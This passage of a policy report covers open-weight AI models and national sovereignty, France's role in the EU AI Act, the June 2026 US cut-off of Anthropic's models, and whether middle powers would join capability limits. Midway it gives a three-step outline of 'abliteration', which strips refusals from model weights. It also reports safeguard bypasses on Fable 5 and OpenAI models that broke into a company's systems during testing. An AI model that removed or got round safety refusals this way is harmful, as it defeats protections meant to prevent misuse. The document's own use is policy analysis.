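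The two policies also have different aims. American intelligence agencies benefited as long as most foreign messages stayed easy to read, so a control that only made strong encryption inconvenient still helped them. A tool-only regime can't rely on inconvenience as much, since one release of a sufficiently dangerous model might defeat it.

The Bernstein case may not protect weights. Patel treated source code as speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas to each other. People can't read weights that way, so a court could let the government restrict them more freely.

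### What an honest survey of open models would count

Suppose the United States banned models that score at least 49% on FrontierCode 2.0, the level of Claude Fable 5.2, and a company argued that foreign models made the ban pointless. The table shows how three open-weight models measure up against the legal criteria.

| Question | Mistral Large 4 | K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | LatamGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
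| Can people download it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the developer outside American jurisdiction? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which American technology does it depend on? | Nvidia chips | Nvidia chips | Meta's Llama 3.1 |
| Is it comparable to the banned models? | No, it scores 19.7% | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |

A survey in the style of the 1990s would count three foreign products, but none of them meets the test. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 training FLOP, however, Large 4 would qualify, as would K-EXAONE 2.0 if LG trained it on more than about 4.5 trillion tokens. LatamGPT would qualify only if the rules included the compute Meta used. Anyone running the survey therefore has to state the forbidden level before counting products.

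It should then:

- Count each original training run once. Apertus alone has more than a hundred derivatives, and listing them all would make the supply look much larger than it is.
- Download and run every model on the list, and have one outside tester measure them all under the same conditions, with refusals removed and good agent software attached.
- Report what hardware each model needs and roughly how many people could get it, because free copies are a sufficient supply only for those who can run them.
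- Record whose chips, base model and teacher model the developer used, and whether it could build a successor without them.
- List Chinese models separately, since they would stop being an outside source if China joined the regime.
- Name whoever paid for the survey, and publish the models that failed as well as those that passed.

Even a careful count of existing AI models would miss developers that could soon build a forbidden one. In the 1990s, almost any country with good programmers could produce strong encryption, so the growing list of products was decent evidence of what foreigners could make next. A forbidden model also requires enough chips, money and experienced staff, and a developer may have all three before it has published anything close to the limit. An AI survey should therefore also list the developers that could reach the forbidden level within two or three years, with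 the size of their clusters and the chips they have on order.

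## What the French government has done about open models

The sixth condition is that a developer's government stays outside the regime. France is the most important government to check because Mistral operates under French law. Since 2023 the French government has resisted binding rules on AI models and helped fund open ones. In November 2026 it led a declaration acknowledging that people can strip the safeguards from published weights, but it doesn't appear to have endorsed any limit on how capable a model may be.

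### The joint paper of November 2023

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt with uses of AI such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for developers of foundation models, then the common term for general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states had to agree on a text before the Act could pass, so the largest states had a lot of influence over it.

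In November, France, Germany and Italy wrote a joint paper opposing those duties. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in place of untested norms. TechInformed reports their argument that the danger comes from how people use AI, not from the underlying models. Developers would have to write model cards, which give basic information about a model, but Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* adds that a code would bind the companies that signed it, so the self-regulation was less mandatory than the proposal's wording suggested.

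A law that covered only applications would place no duties on a developer who published the weights of an autonomous model. Regulators would then have to find each person who misused a copy.

### What France gained and what it failed to get

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after a session of about 36 hours.

| Question | Joint paper | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Do developers have legal duties? | No, only codes of conduct | Yes, with exemptions for free and open models |
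| Are there fines? | Not at first | Yes |
| Does the law regulate the technology itself? | No, only its applications | Yes, with extra duties for systemic-risk models |
| What are codes for? | They replace legal duties | They offer a voluntary way to comply |

France's main gains in the EU AI Act were the open-source exemptions and a high compute threshold for the extra duties, though the Commission can lower that threshold later. France also got an exemption for military and national-security uses, so the Act doesn't cover the French armed forces' use of Mistral's models. It failed to keep legal duties and fines out of the Act.

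Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the result as a major victory for big technology companies. It notes that Parliament lost most of the binding duties it had wanted, and that only GPT-4 met the threshold at the time. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable". Macron was less satisfied, complaining in Toulouse days after the deal that Europe would regulate "things that we will no longer produce or invent". France kept asking for changes, including better protection of trade secrets, until the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 2 February 2024.

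The high threshold soon protected Mistral less. Large 2, which the company released that July, would have reached 10^25 FLOP if the company trained it on about 13.6 trillion tokens, and other developers were already training on more than that.

### The dispute over Mistral's influence

Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. France's ethics authority for public officials had barred him from lobbying or owning shares in technology companies for three years, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. Corporate Europe Observatory says the lobbying ban applied only to his former colleagues in government. It also says he helped start an open letter against the draft Act, signed by 150 European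 companies, and reportedly gained €23 million on his Mistral shares.

In the French Senate, Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of influencing the government's position to weaken the Act, as PYMNTS reported. Jean-Noël Barrot, then the digital minister, denied the allegations and pointed to the ethics authority's role in preventing conflicts of interest. The authority later confirmed it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). The outcome does not appear to be public.

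O answered questions about the Act under oath in May 2026, before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. He said that his positions had not changed at all (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). Critics cite a 2022 speech in which O, then a minister, called for more regulation. That speech can be reconciled with his current view, because the 2022 draft regulated uses, which he still supports. He told the inquiry that he regretted the delay to the rules for high-risk AI, including products for children, even though those rules would burden his own new company. But he objects to regulating a model by its training compute, whatever people use it for.

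Other parts of the testimony are weaker. O said the provisions he opposed dated from September 2023, but Parliament had already voted for duties on foundation models that June. He also said that developers must seek authorisation above a certain level of training compute, but the Act requires them only to notify the Commission.

The evidence that Mistral changed the government's mind is mostly circumstantial. Corporate Europe Observatory cites Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, who attended a dinner with Macron to which Mistral was also invited. Polu wrote afterwards that the state had made an announcement based on something he had said a week earlier. His account shows that start-ups had remarkable access, but not that the announcement concerned the AI Act. The French government also had its own reasons to want a national AI company. Germany took the same position, and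 Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries in six months. Mistral's lobbying probably strengthened a view that French officials already held.

On 26 February 2024, 24 days after the ambassadors' vote, Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's models through its cloud. Mistral launched its first closed flagship model the same day. The timing embarrassed the French government, which had defended Mistral as a European alternative to American companies. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal had already been in preparation during the negotiations, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

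Mensch replied that Mistral was still committed to open-weight models and asked for patience. The small size of the investment also counts against the accusation, since €15 million was less than 1% of Mistral's valuation of about €2 billion. In May 2024 the British competition authority decided that the partnership did not qualify for investigation as a merger. The two companies could still have shared a lobbying interest, because both benefited from lighter duties on models.

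### Public money and computing

In September 2023 the government set up a commission on generative AI, led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. Its members included Mensch, O and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent defender of open models. The commission's March 2024 report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, favoured open development while also proposing a world AI organisation to evaluate and oversee AI systems. It called for €27 billion of investment over five years, but the government did not adopt the full budget.

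The state has also paid directly for open models. In 2023 it offered €40 million for "digital commons" in generative AI, meaning models, datasets and tools that anyone can reuse. One winner was OpenLLM-France, a consortium led by the software company Linagora. It trained Lucie, a model with about 7 billion weights, on roughly 3 trillion tokens and published it with its training data in January 2025. Training took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the EU's rough compute threshold for a general-purpose model. Linagora took Lucie's public chatbot offline within days, after users mocked its errors.

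Lucie's developers trained it on Jean Zay, the public supercomputer also used to train BLOOM. The state has since added 1,456 H100 chips to it. A project using all of them for 90 days at 35% of their top speed could complete about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would exceed MIRI's limit. Mistral's cluster is more than six times as fast. For a larger run, the French state would have to rely on Mistral's machines or on the data centres that private investors have promised.

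### The Paris summit of February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Earlier summits at Bletchley Park in Britain and in Seoul had focused on severe risks from advanced models. The French organisers made trust in AI one of five themes, alongside public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, and international governance.

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a non-binding declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which set no limit on models. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation.

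The summit's main contribution to openness was Current AI, a foundation that supports public-interest AI, including open datasets and tools. Its founder, Martin Tisné, had served on the French AI commission. The foundation started with $400 million from governments, charities and companies and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. That money could help small developers substantially, but it is not intended for training a frontier model.

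Macron also announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in France, mostly private and mostly for data centres. The UAE promised €30 billion to €50 billion of it. That May, the Emirati fund MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia announced a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris. If each chip needed 2.6 kilowatts, as in Mistral's present cluster, the full campus could power over 500,000 chips. The partners still have to build it, and the US government could restrict access to the chips.

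Safety researchers thought the organisers had neglected safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity. The criticism seems fair for the declaration, which said little about severe risks. The summit was also the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul, and Mistral, France's leading developer, appears to have missed it. The organisers could reply that a broader agenda attracted more countries, many of which cared more about access to AI than about controlling it.

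France set up a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, less than two weeks before the summit. It coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer-science institute Inria, and has no separate legal status. It can help the state test models, but its founding mission gives it no power to block a release.

### What France has said on open models

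French support for open models became more closely tied to digital sovereignty, a state's ability to run the digital systems it depends on without another state's permission. In a speech at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris in June 2026, the month Anthropic had to suspend two models, Macron called for support for open source and a preference for European technology (Lellouche, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*, 2026). Earlier that month, Mensch had argued that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026).

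The first clear qualification came on 9 November 2026, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). In the full text, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), frontier developers acknowledge "the risk posed by the removal or circumvention of safeguards, including abliteration" and agree that efforts to address this risk should preserve the benefits of open-weight development.

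Abliteration is a way to remove a model's refusals without ordinary fine-tuning:

1. Someone runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the numbers it produces internally.
2. They average each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a pattern, called a direction, that is strongest when the model is about to refuse.
3. They adjust the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern.

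The method needs access to the weights, so it is mainly a problem for open models. The declaration mentions the problem but doesn't require developers to solve it before publishing a model. It also calls for developers to be able to shut down model operations "within their control, including during training and internal use", which an open model's developer can guarantee only until release.

### What France has said on limits to capability

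On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They also proposed exploring an international institution that could verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting rather than a ban, but setting such thresholds would still be a step towards limits on capability.

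Germany, Spain, Canada and the UAE were among the first signatories, but France was not. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* points out that not signing is different from opposing the text, and that Britain, Japan, India and South Korea had not signed either. France's absence is still notable because its own AI commission had proposed an international organisation in 2024.

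Seven weeks later, France listed the September call among the efforts that had helped lead to the Paris declaration. The declaration also cites the AI meeting held at Evian by the G7, which France chaired in 2026. Its signatories name loss of control as a risk and promise "strict compliance", throughout a model's life, with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This is a real change from 2023, when France wanted the law to regulate only the uses of models and not the models themselves. But the declaration isn't a treaty, and it doesn't specify what the standards should be or which models nobody should build.

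In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French Centre for AI Safety, a research group, said it lacked enforcement power. Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Stanciuc counts six signatory countries, while the Government of the Netherlands lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

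Macron has kept pressing for faster development. On 3 December, Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported his appeal to Europe to keep up with the United States and China. He can't stand in the presidential election in spring 2027, and Euronews' *What AI policy for France's next president?* (2026) treats AI as one of the election issues. The next president could drop the Paris commitments without changing any law, or ask Parliament and the EU to make them binding.

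## Weighing the sovereignty case for open models

Governments that favour open models often cite digital sovereignty. A foreign state can cut off access to a closed model, whereas nobody can recall published weights. The United States showed that this worry was realistic in June 2026, when it blocked foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. But the sovereignty case combines several arguments, and private copies or better contracts would meet most of them.

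### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

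On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

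The two sides disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, thought that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), called the flaws minor and said other public models could find them. In Anthropic's later tests, Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model, could also find them. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get by downloading a Chinese model.

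On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, which restored access for some American organisations. Commerce lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter filter. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models for testing.

### The disputed legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about goods that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly because the order covered every foreigner in the world.

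Both grounds also depend on whether using a model online counts as an export. Commerce had long advised companies that remote use of cloud software did not count as one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who prompts a model never receives its weights or code, so calling this a release of technology is "a considerable stretch". Commerce could reply that a rival can distil a model from its answers. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible, but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover it.

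An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. The order ended a week later, so a court may never settle the question. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the letter had not needed review by other departments. S&P Global (2026) quotes him warning of "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Commerce could therefore try another such order, though not against published weights.

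### How allied governments reacted

Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Earlier in June, the EU and Anthropic had agreed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could use Mythos 5 (German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*). The order cut off ENISA too, and the EU had to negotiate with the White House to get access back. The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026)).

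Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron explored ways for trusted partners to use the most advanced models during the G7 summit in Evian. His prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that French civil servants would get a tool based on Mistral's models.

Some politicians probably overstated the harm. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals had lost a model they were piloting, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. The cut-off lasted 18 days, and users could still use Anthropic's older models. The episode is strong evidence that the US government will cut off allies without warning, but it is little guide to how much harm a long cut-off would do.

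### Hugging Face's choice of a Chinese model

In July 2026 Hugging Face found that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models online. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and the sensitive data never left the company. OpenAI later announced that two of its models had carried out the break-in during testing (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

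Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in saying this. Hugging Face is also an American company that no government had cut off, so the case isn't really about sovereignty. A provider could solve the problem by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5. Hugging Face said the case was "not an argument against safety measures".

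Still, the staff could get the model immediately during an emergency only because its weights were public. They also didn't need a model made in their own country. A state can rely on anyone's published weights for continued access, including those from a rival country.

### Six arguments and what each one needs

| Argument | What would meet it without publication | What publication adds |
|---|---|---|
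| Continued access | A private copy of the weights from a supplier outside American jurisdiction | Copies for users who can't negotiate one |
| Control of data | A closed model on the customer's own machines | Little, except a lower price |
| Inspection and adaptation | Access to the weights for auditors, and paid fine-tuning | Checks and changes by anyone |
| Language and culture | A commercial or shared model that works well in the language | A base that small teams can adapt cheaply |
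| Domestic industry | Public contracts and investment | Free models for local firms and their foreign rivals |
| Bargaining power | Control of something scarce, or a private fallback | A fallback for every country |

Lecornu bases his argument on continued access, saying "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners" (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*). A contract with an American company does not guarantee access, as ENISA found. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*), but the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that hosting on French soil might help in negotiations with Washington without preventing a cut-off. The June letter required licences for transfers within foreign countries, so a similar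 order could restrict American weights already stored in Europe. A private copy of a Mistral model would avoid that problem without requiring Mistral to publish the weights.

**Control of data** also matters to the French council. Cameron Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance, recalls that the leaks led foreign customers to look for European data centres (Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). Those customers needed local control of the machines, which is possible with a closed model if its developer lets customers run it themselves.

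The case for publishing weights is stronger when it rests on inspection and adaptation. The French council argues that the trend against open models undermines independent audits. EU regulators can already demand access to a closed model, but a university or newspaper can't. The council also wants researchers to have access to training data, so published weights would only partly satisfy it.

**Language and culture** motivate Leslie Teo, who leads Singapore's SEA-LION programme. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that he wants global models to represent Southeast Asia's cultures too, and doesn't aim to replace those models. A commercial model with excellent Khmer would meet much of that need, but companies have little reason to build one for a small market. Openness can also conflict with a community's wishes. The Māori organisation Te Hiku Media licenses its speech recordings on terms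 that keep the benefits with the community, so it might not want them used to train a fully open model.

Florian Douetteau, head of the French AI company Dataiku, is concerned with **domestic industry** and called the June order a "fantastic moment" for Europe to invest in its own models. Customers can support a local developer by buying its closed models. Cohere reported a "huge" increase in enquiries after the order. It had recently bought Aleph Alpha in a deal presented as an alliance between Canada and Germany.

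Canadian prime minister Mark Carney argues for a coalition of middle powers partly because it would give them bargaining power. Its members would share computing and use their companies' place in the technology supply chain to negotiate. Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, objects that a published model adds no bargaining power, because its owner can't threaten to withhold it. Switzerland, for example, can't trade access to Apertus for anything. Christoph is right that an open model can't be used as a threat, but a country that can fall back on a usable open model also has less to fear when others threaten to cut off access to theirs.

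Christoph adds that leverage weakens when it is used. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Korean buyers found suppliers elsewhere. The June order may likewise lead customers of American AI companies to find other suppliers.

### What would keep working after a cut-off

If a Dutch ministry ran Mistral Large 4 on four Nvidia chips in its own building and Washington stopped all American AI exports to Europe, the model would keep working that day because it doesn't need a connection to an outside server. If the ministry had rented the chips from an American cloud company, it would still have the weights but might have nowhere to run them. Many European users would have this problem, since the EU gets 70% of its cloud computing from outside, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Buying a "sovereign"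 system may not solve it, because some contracts let the supplier update or disable the system remotely, Quartz warns.

After a year or two, failing chips would become a problem for both the ministry and Mistral. Mistral might publish corrections for the model, but a shortage of chips would slow its work on a better one. Open weights therefore give a country time to negotiate or find other suppliers. A country with open weights could easily have got through the 18 days of the June order, but would have struggled if the order had lasted several years.

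### Whether national models are worth the money

Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. Critics say many of these projects duplicate one another, and that Nvidia benefits from the duplication. Christoph notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told governments since 2024 that every country must own the production of its own intelligence, which would require chips that Nvidia sells.

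ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, says GPT-5 reportedly cost $500 million per training run, and that forecasters expected the four largest American cloud companies to make $690 billion in capital investments in 2026. Its other examples include India's $1.25 billion AI programme. Comparing these figures is a bit unfair because much of the American spending pays to serve customers worldwide. A national fallback has to be good enough for essential work, but it doesn't have to serve a billion people.

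Christoph estimates that Apertus used more than 10 million chip-hours, presumably including experiments as well as the main run. At the rental prices used earlier, that would cost $20 million to $30 million. He argues that the money bought less capability than commercial access would have, and that the project belongs in the research budget. Apertus's developers could reply that they also trained staff and published a method others can reuse. But if the goal was only continued access, Christoph has a point, because Switzerland could have downloaded a stronger model for free.

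Most of the money goes on infrastructure. The European Commission's June sovereignty package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud, AI and open-source software, but the Commission hasn't settled who will pay. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Nolan that Europe should focus on smaller, more efficient models, and asked whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify an all-out race. Her approach works for many office tasks, but the gap is much wider in difficult programming, as Large 4's results on FrontierCode show.

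Critics also suggest cheaper protection. Christoph recommends contracts with several vendors, tested plans for switching between them, and escrow, in which a third party holds a supplier's code in case the supplier fails to deliver. Using several American vendors would give little protection against an American order. In the same month, Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. To protect against such an order, at least one vendor would have to be outside American control, and escrow would have to include the weights.

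Countries could also share the cost. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Researchers at Cambridge have proposed an "Airbus for AI", a public company owned by several middle-income countries. Tzu Kit Chan, a Malaysian AI strategist, doubts that such projects would produce much for the money. A shared closed model could still meet most of the sovereignty arguments if every member held a copy of the weights. Otherwise, members would depend on whichever partner ran the servers instead of on Washington.

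### Why a state might want a model it would never build

Tool-only rules that applied equally to Americans would answer the Commission's complaint about discrimination, but other countries would still fear being cut off, because they would still depend on American companies for many of the permitted tools. Members could safely share the weights of narrow systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, but sharing the weights of a general language model would let a recipient turn the tool into an agent.

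A government that supported the rules could still want a forbidden model. Suppose a small European state does not want to build a general autonomous system, but a developer elsewhere publishes one. The state's security agency would want a copy to test the country's defences, and other ministries might want one in case their usual suppliers cut them off. The download would be almost free, and without it the state would be weaker than neighbours who had a copy. The state would therefore have less reason to pressure the developer before release or to help remove the files afterwards.

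The regime's leading members could reduce this temptation by guaranteeing access to permitted tools and letting allies test dangerous models in guarded facilities. After June 2026, however, allies would have good reason to distrust any guarantee under which Americans held the only copies of the weights.

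## Judging whether allied and middle-power governments would stay outside

A government that distrusts American guarantees might still join a tool-only regime if staying outside were worse for it than joining. No government has had to make that choice, because no such regime exists yet. An assessor has to predict each government's choice from what it has said, signed and funded.

### Five questions for each government

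1. What is its official position on limiting capability or autonomy? Promising to test models is much weaker than requiring approval for them or banning some of them.
2. What has it signed, and does the text bind it?
3. How much money and prestige has it put into a domestic developer?
4. How far does it depend on the United States for chips and defence?
5. What would it get by joining that it couldn't get outside?

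Laws and budgets are better evidence than speeches, but reading a government's statements in order also helps, as the British case shows. In December 2025 a minister, Kanishka Narayan, accepted in a written answer that superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The next month a Labour peer, Lord Hunt, asked about plans for an international moratorium, and the minister who replied began with AI's "transformative potential" (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In February, Lord Leong told the House of Lords, "We will legislate where necessary, but we will do so carefully" (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

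Britain has become more active in AI diplomacy without accepting any limit at home. In September the government declined to support a bill banning superintelligence. Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that by mid-November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called Britain "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation. Britain had also signed the Paris declaration by then.

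The table applies the five questions to nine governments. "September call" means the leaders' statement of 21 September 2026 that Finland and Norway organised.

| Government | Position on limits | Signed | Stake in a developer | Dependence on the US | What joining would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Accepts safety standards, no ceiling | Paris declaration | Mistral, as shareholder and customer | Chips; has its own nuclear weapons | Influence over the rules |
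| EU | Duties for the largest models, no ceiling | September call | Mistral and EUROPA | Chips, cloud and, for most members, defence | Equal rules for American companies |
| UK | Opposes a ban on superintelligence | Paris declaration | No large open-weight developer | Chips, cloud, intelligence and missiles | A leading diplomatic role |
| UAE | Supports oversight, no ceiling | September call | TII and IFM, both state-funded | Chip licences and military protection | A steadier chip supply |
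| India | 2025 guidelines favour "innovation over restraint" | Neither | BharatGen and Sarvam | Chips, but no alliance | Cheap access to permitted tools |
| South Korea | Safety duties above 10^26 FLOP, no ceiling | Neither | Three teams and a planned frontier project | Chips and about 28,500 troops | Good relations with its main ally |
| Japan | 2025 law promotes AI and has no penalties | Paris declaration | A planned trillion-weight model | Chips and about 55,000 troops | Limits on China too |
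| Canada | Wants a body to set norms and constraints | Both | Cohere | Chips, defence and most of its exports | Influence over its neighbour |
| Brazil | Senate passed a risk-based bill in 2024 | Neither | Small | Chip licences since November 2026 | Access to chips and tools |

Canada is the only one of the nine to have signed both texts. Neither text is binding or limits capability, so a signature shows interest in controls but not a willingness to stop a developer. A missing signature shows even less, since Britain and Japan did not sign the first text in September but signed in Paris seven weeks later. More governments may also sign, because the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) remains open to new endorsements.

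One passage in the Paris declaration could eventually affect open weights more than its general promises do. In the version from the Government of the Netherlands, policymakers recognise the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". A French law that made Mistral pay for harm its published models caused abroad might deter a risky release without banning it, but the declaration leaves each country to decide whether to pass such a law.

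Each government's answer also depends on where the regime sets its compute limit, and a government could sincerely support a high limit but refuse a low one. *Keep the Future Human* proposes an outright limit of 10^27 FLOP. None of the nine would have to cancel a known national project under that limit, though some projects might need approval. Korea's planned cluster would perform only about a tenth of that computation in 90 days. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24, France, the UAE and Korea would have to stop training models as large as those they publish now, and India would probably have to cancel Sarvam's next model.

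### Why they might stay out

The most immediate reason is that the United States opposes a regime. At the United Nations in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Stanciuc notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting that month, but the United States didn't sign.

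American opposition also makes the other governments' statements harder to interpret. A leader risks little by calling for strict controls while Washington is certain to block them. If Washington dropped its opposition, some of the same leaders might come out against the controls.

That could happen. The Sanders–Casar bill, which according to Cappelletti would punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, had little chance in a Republican Congress. But Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes AI legislation generally more likely to pass. Trump could still veto it, and many Democrats may not want a ban.

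Growth plans are the second reason these governments might stay outside. In its November 2025 guidelines, India saw no need for a separate AI law. South Korea wants to be among the top three AI powers and is seeking money for its frontier project. A minister who had just defended that budget would find it awkward to support a treaty that outlawed the project's computing cluster.

Governments also fear that a rule led by Washington would preserve American advantages. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's foreign users strengthened that fear. Even an equal limit on new training would leave American and Chinese companies with the strongest existing models, most of the chips and the most experienced staff. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant research skills. If American and Chinese law stopped them from working on general AI, a country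 outside the regime could offer them jobs, so staying out would become more attractive as the regime grew stricter.

### Why they might join, or lead

These governments would also give up less than the superpowers would, because even South Korea doesn't expect to match the American companies. A country that can't win the race has good reason to want it stopped, provided the likely winners stop too.

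Some leaders now argue roughly this way. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), describes an informal alliance between the leaders of Norway, Canada and France. When Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney about a plan for AI rules, Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Those constraints could include limits on capability, but Carney doesn't seem to have said what kind he means.

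This is a sharp change for Canada, whose AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that the country would put less weight on warnings and regulation. Canada's position changed in 15 months and could change back, so its two signatures are weaker evidence than they seem.

Parliamentary pressure is strongest in Britain. In September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the Artificial Superintelligence Bill and to seek a treaty during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems. On 19 November, Ben Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, led what Davies calls the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. The signatories are about one in twenty of the members of both houses,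 and neither a letter nor a backbench debate binds the government.

Voters seem more willing than ministers to back a ban, at least in Britain. A YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025 found 60% in favour of banning AI smarter than humans. ControlAI campaigns for such a ban, so the result needs some caution. Opinion elsewhere varies a lot. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Brazilians said they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew didn't ask about bans, but the results suggest that a Korean government would face little pressure from voters to join one.

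Canada also has a developer that a tool-only regime would help. In June 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million in donations. It is building what Bengio calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One intended use is to supervise agents:

1. An agent proposes an action, such as deleting a set of files.
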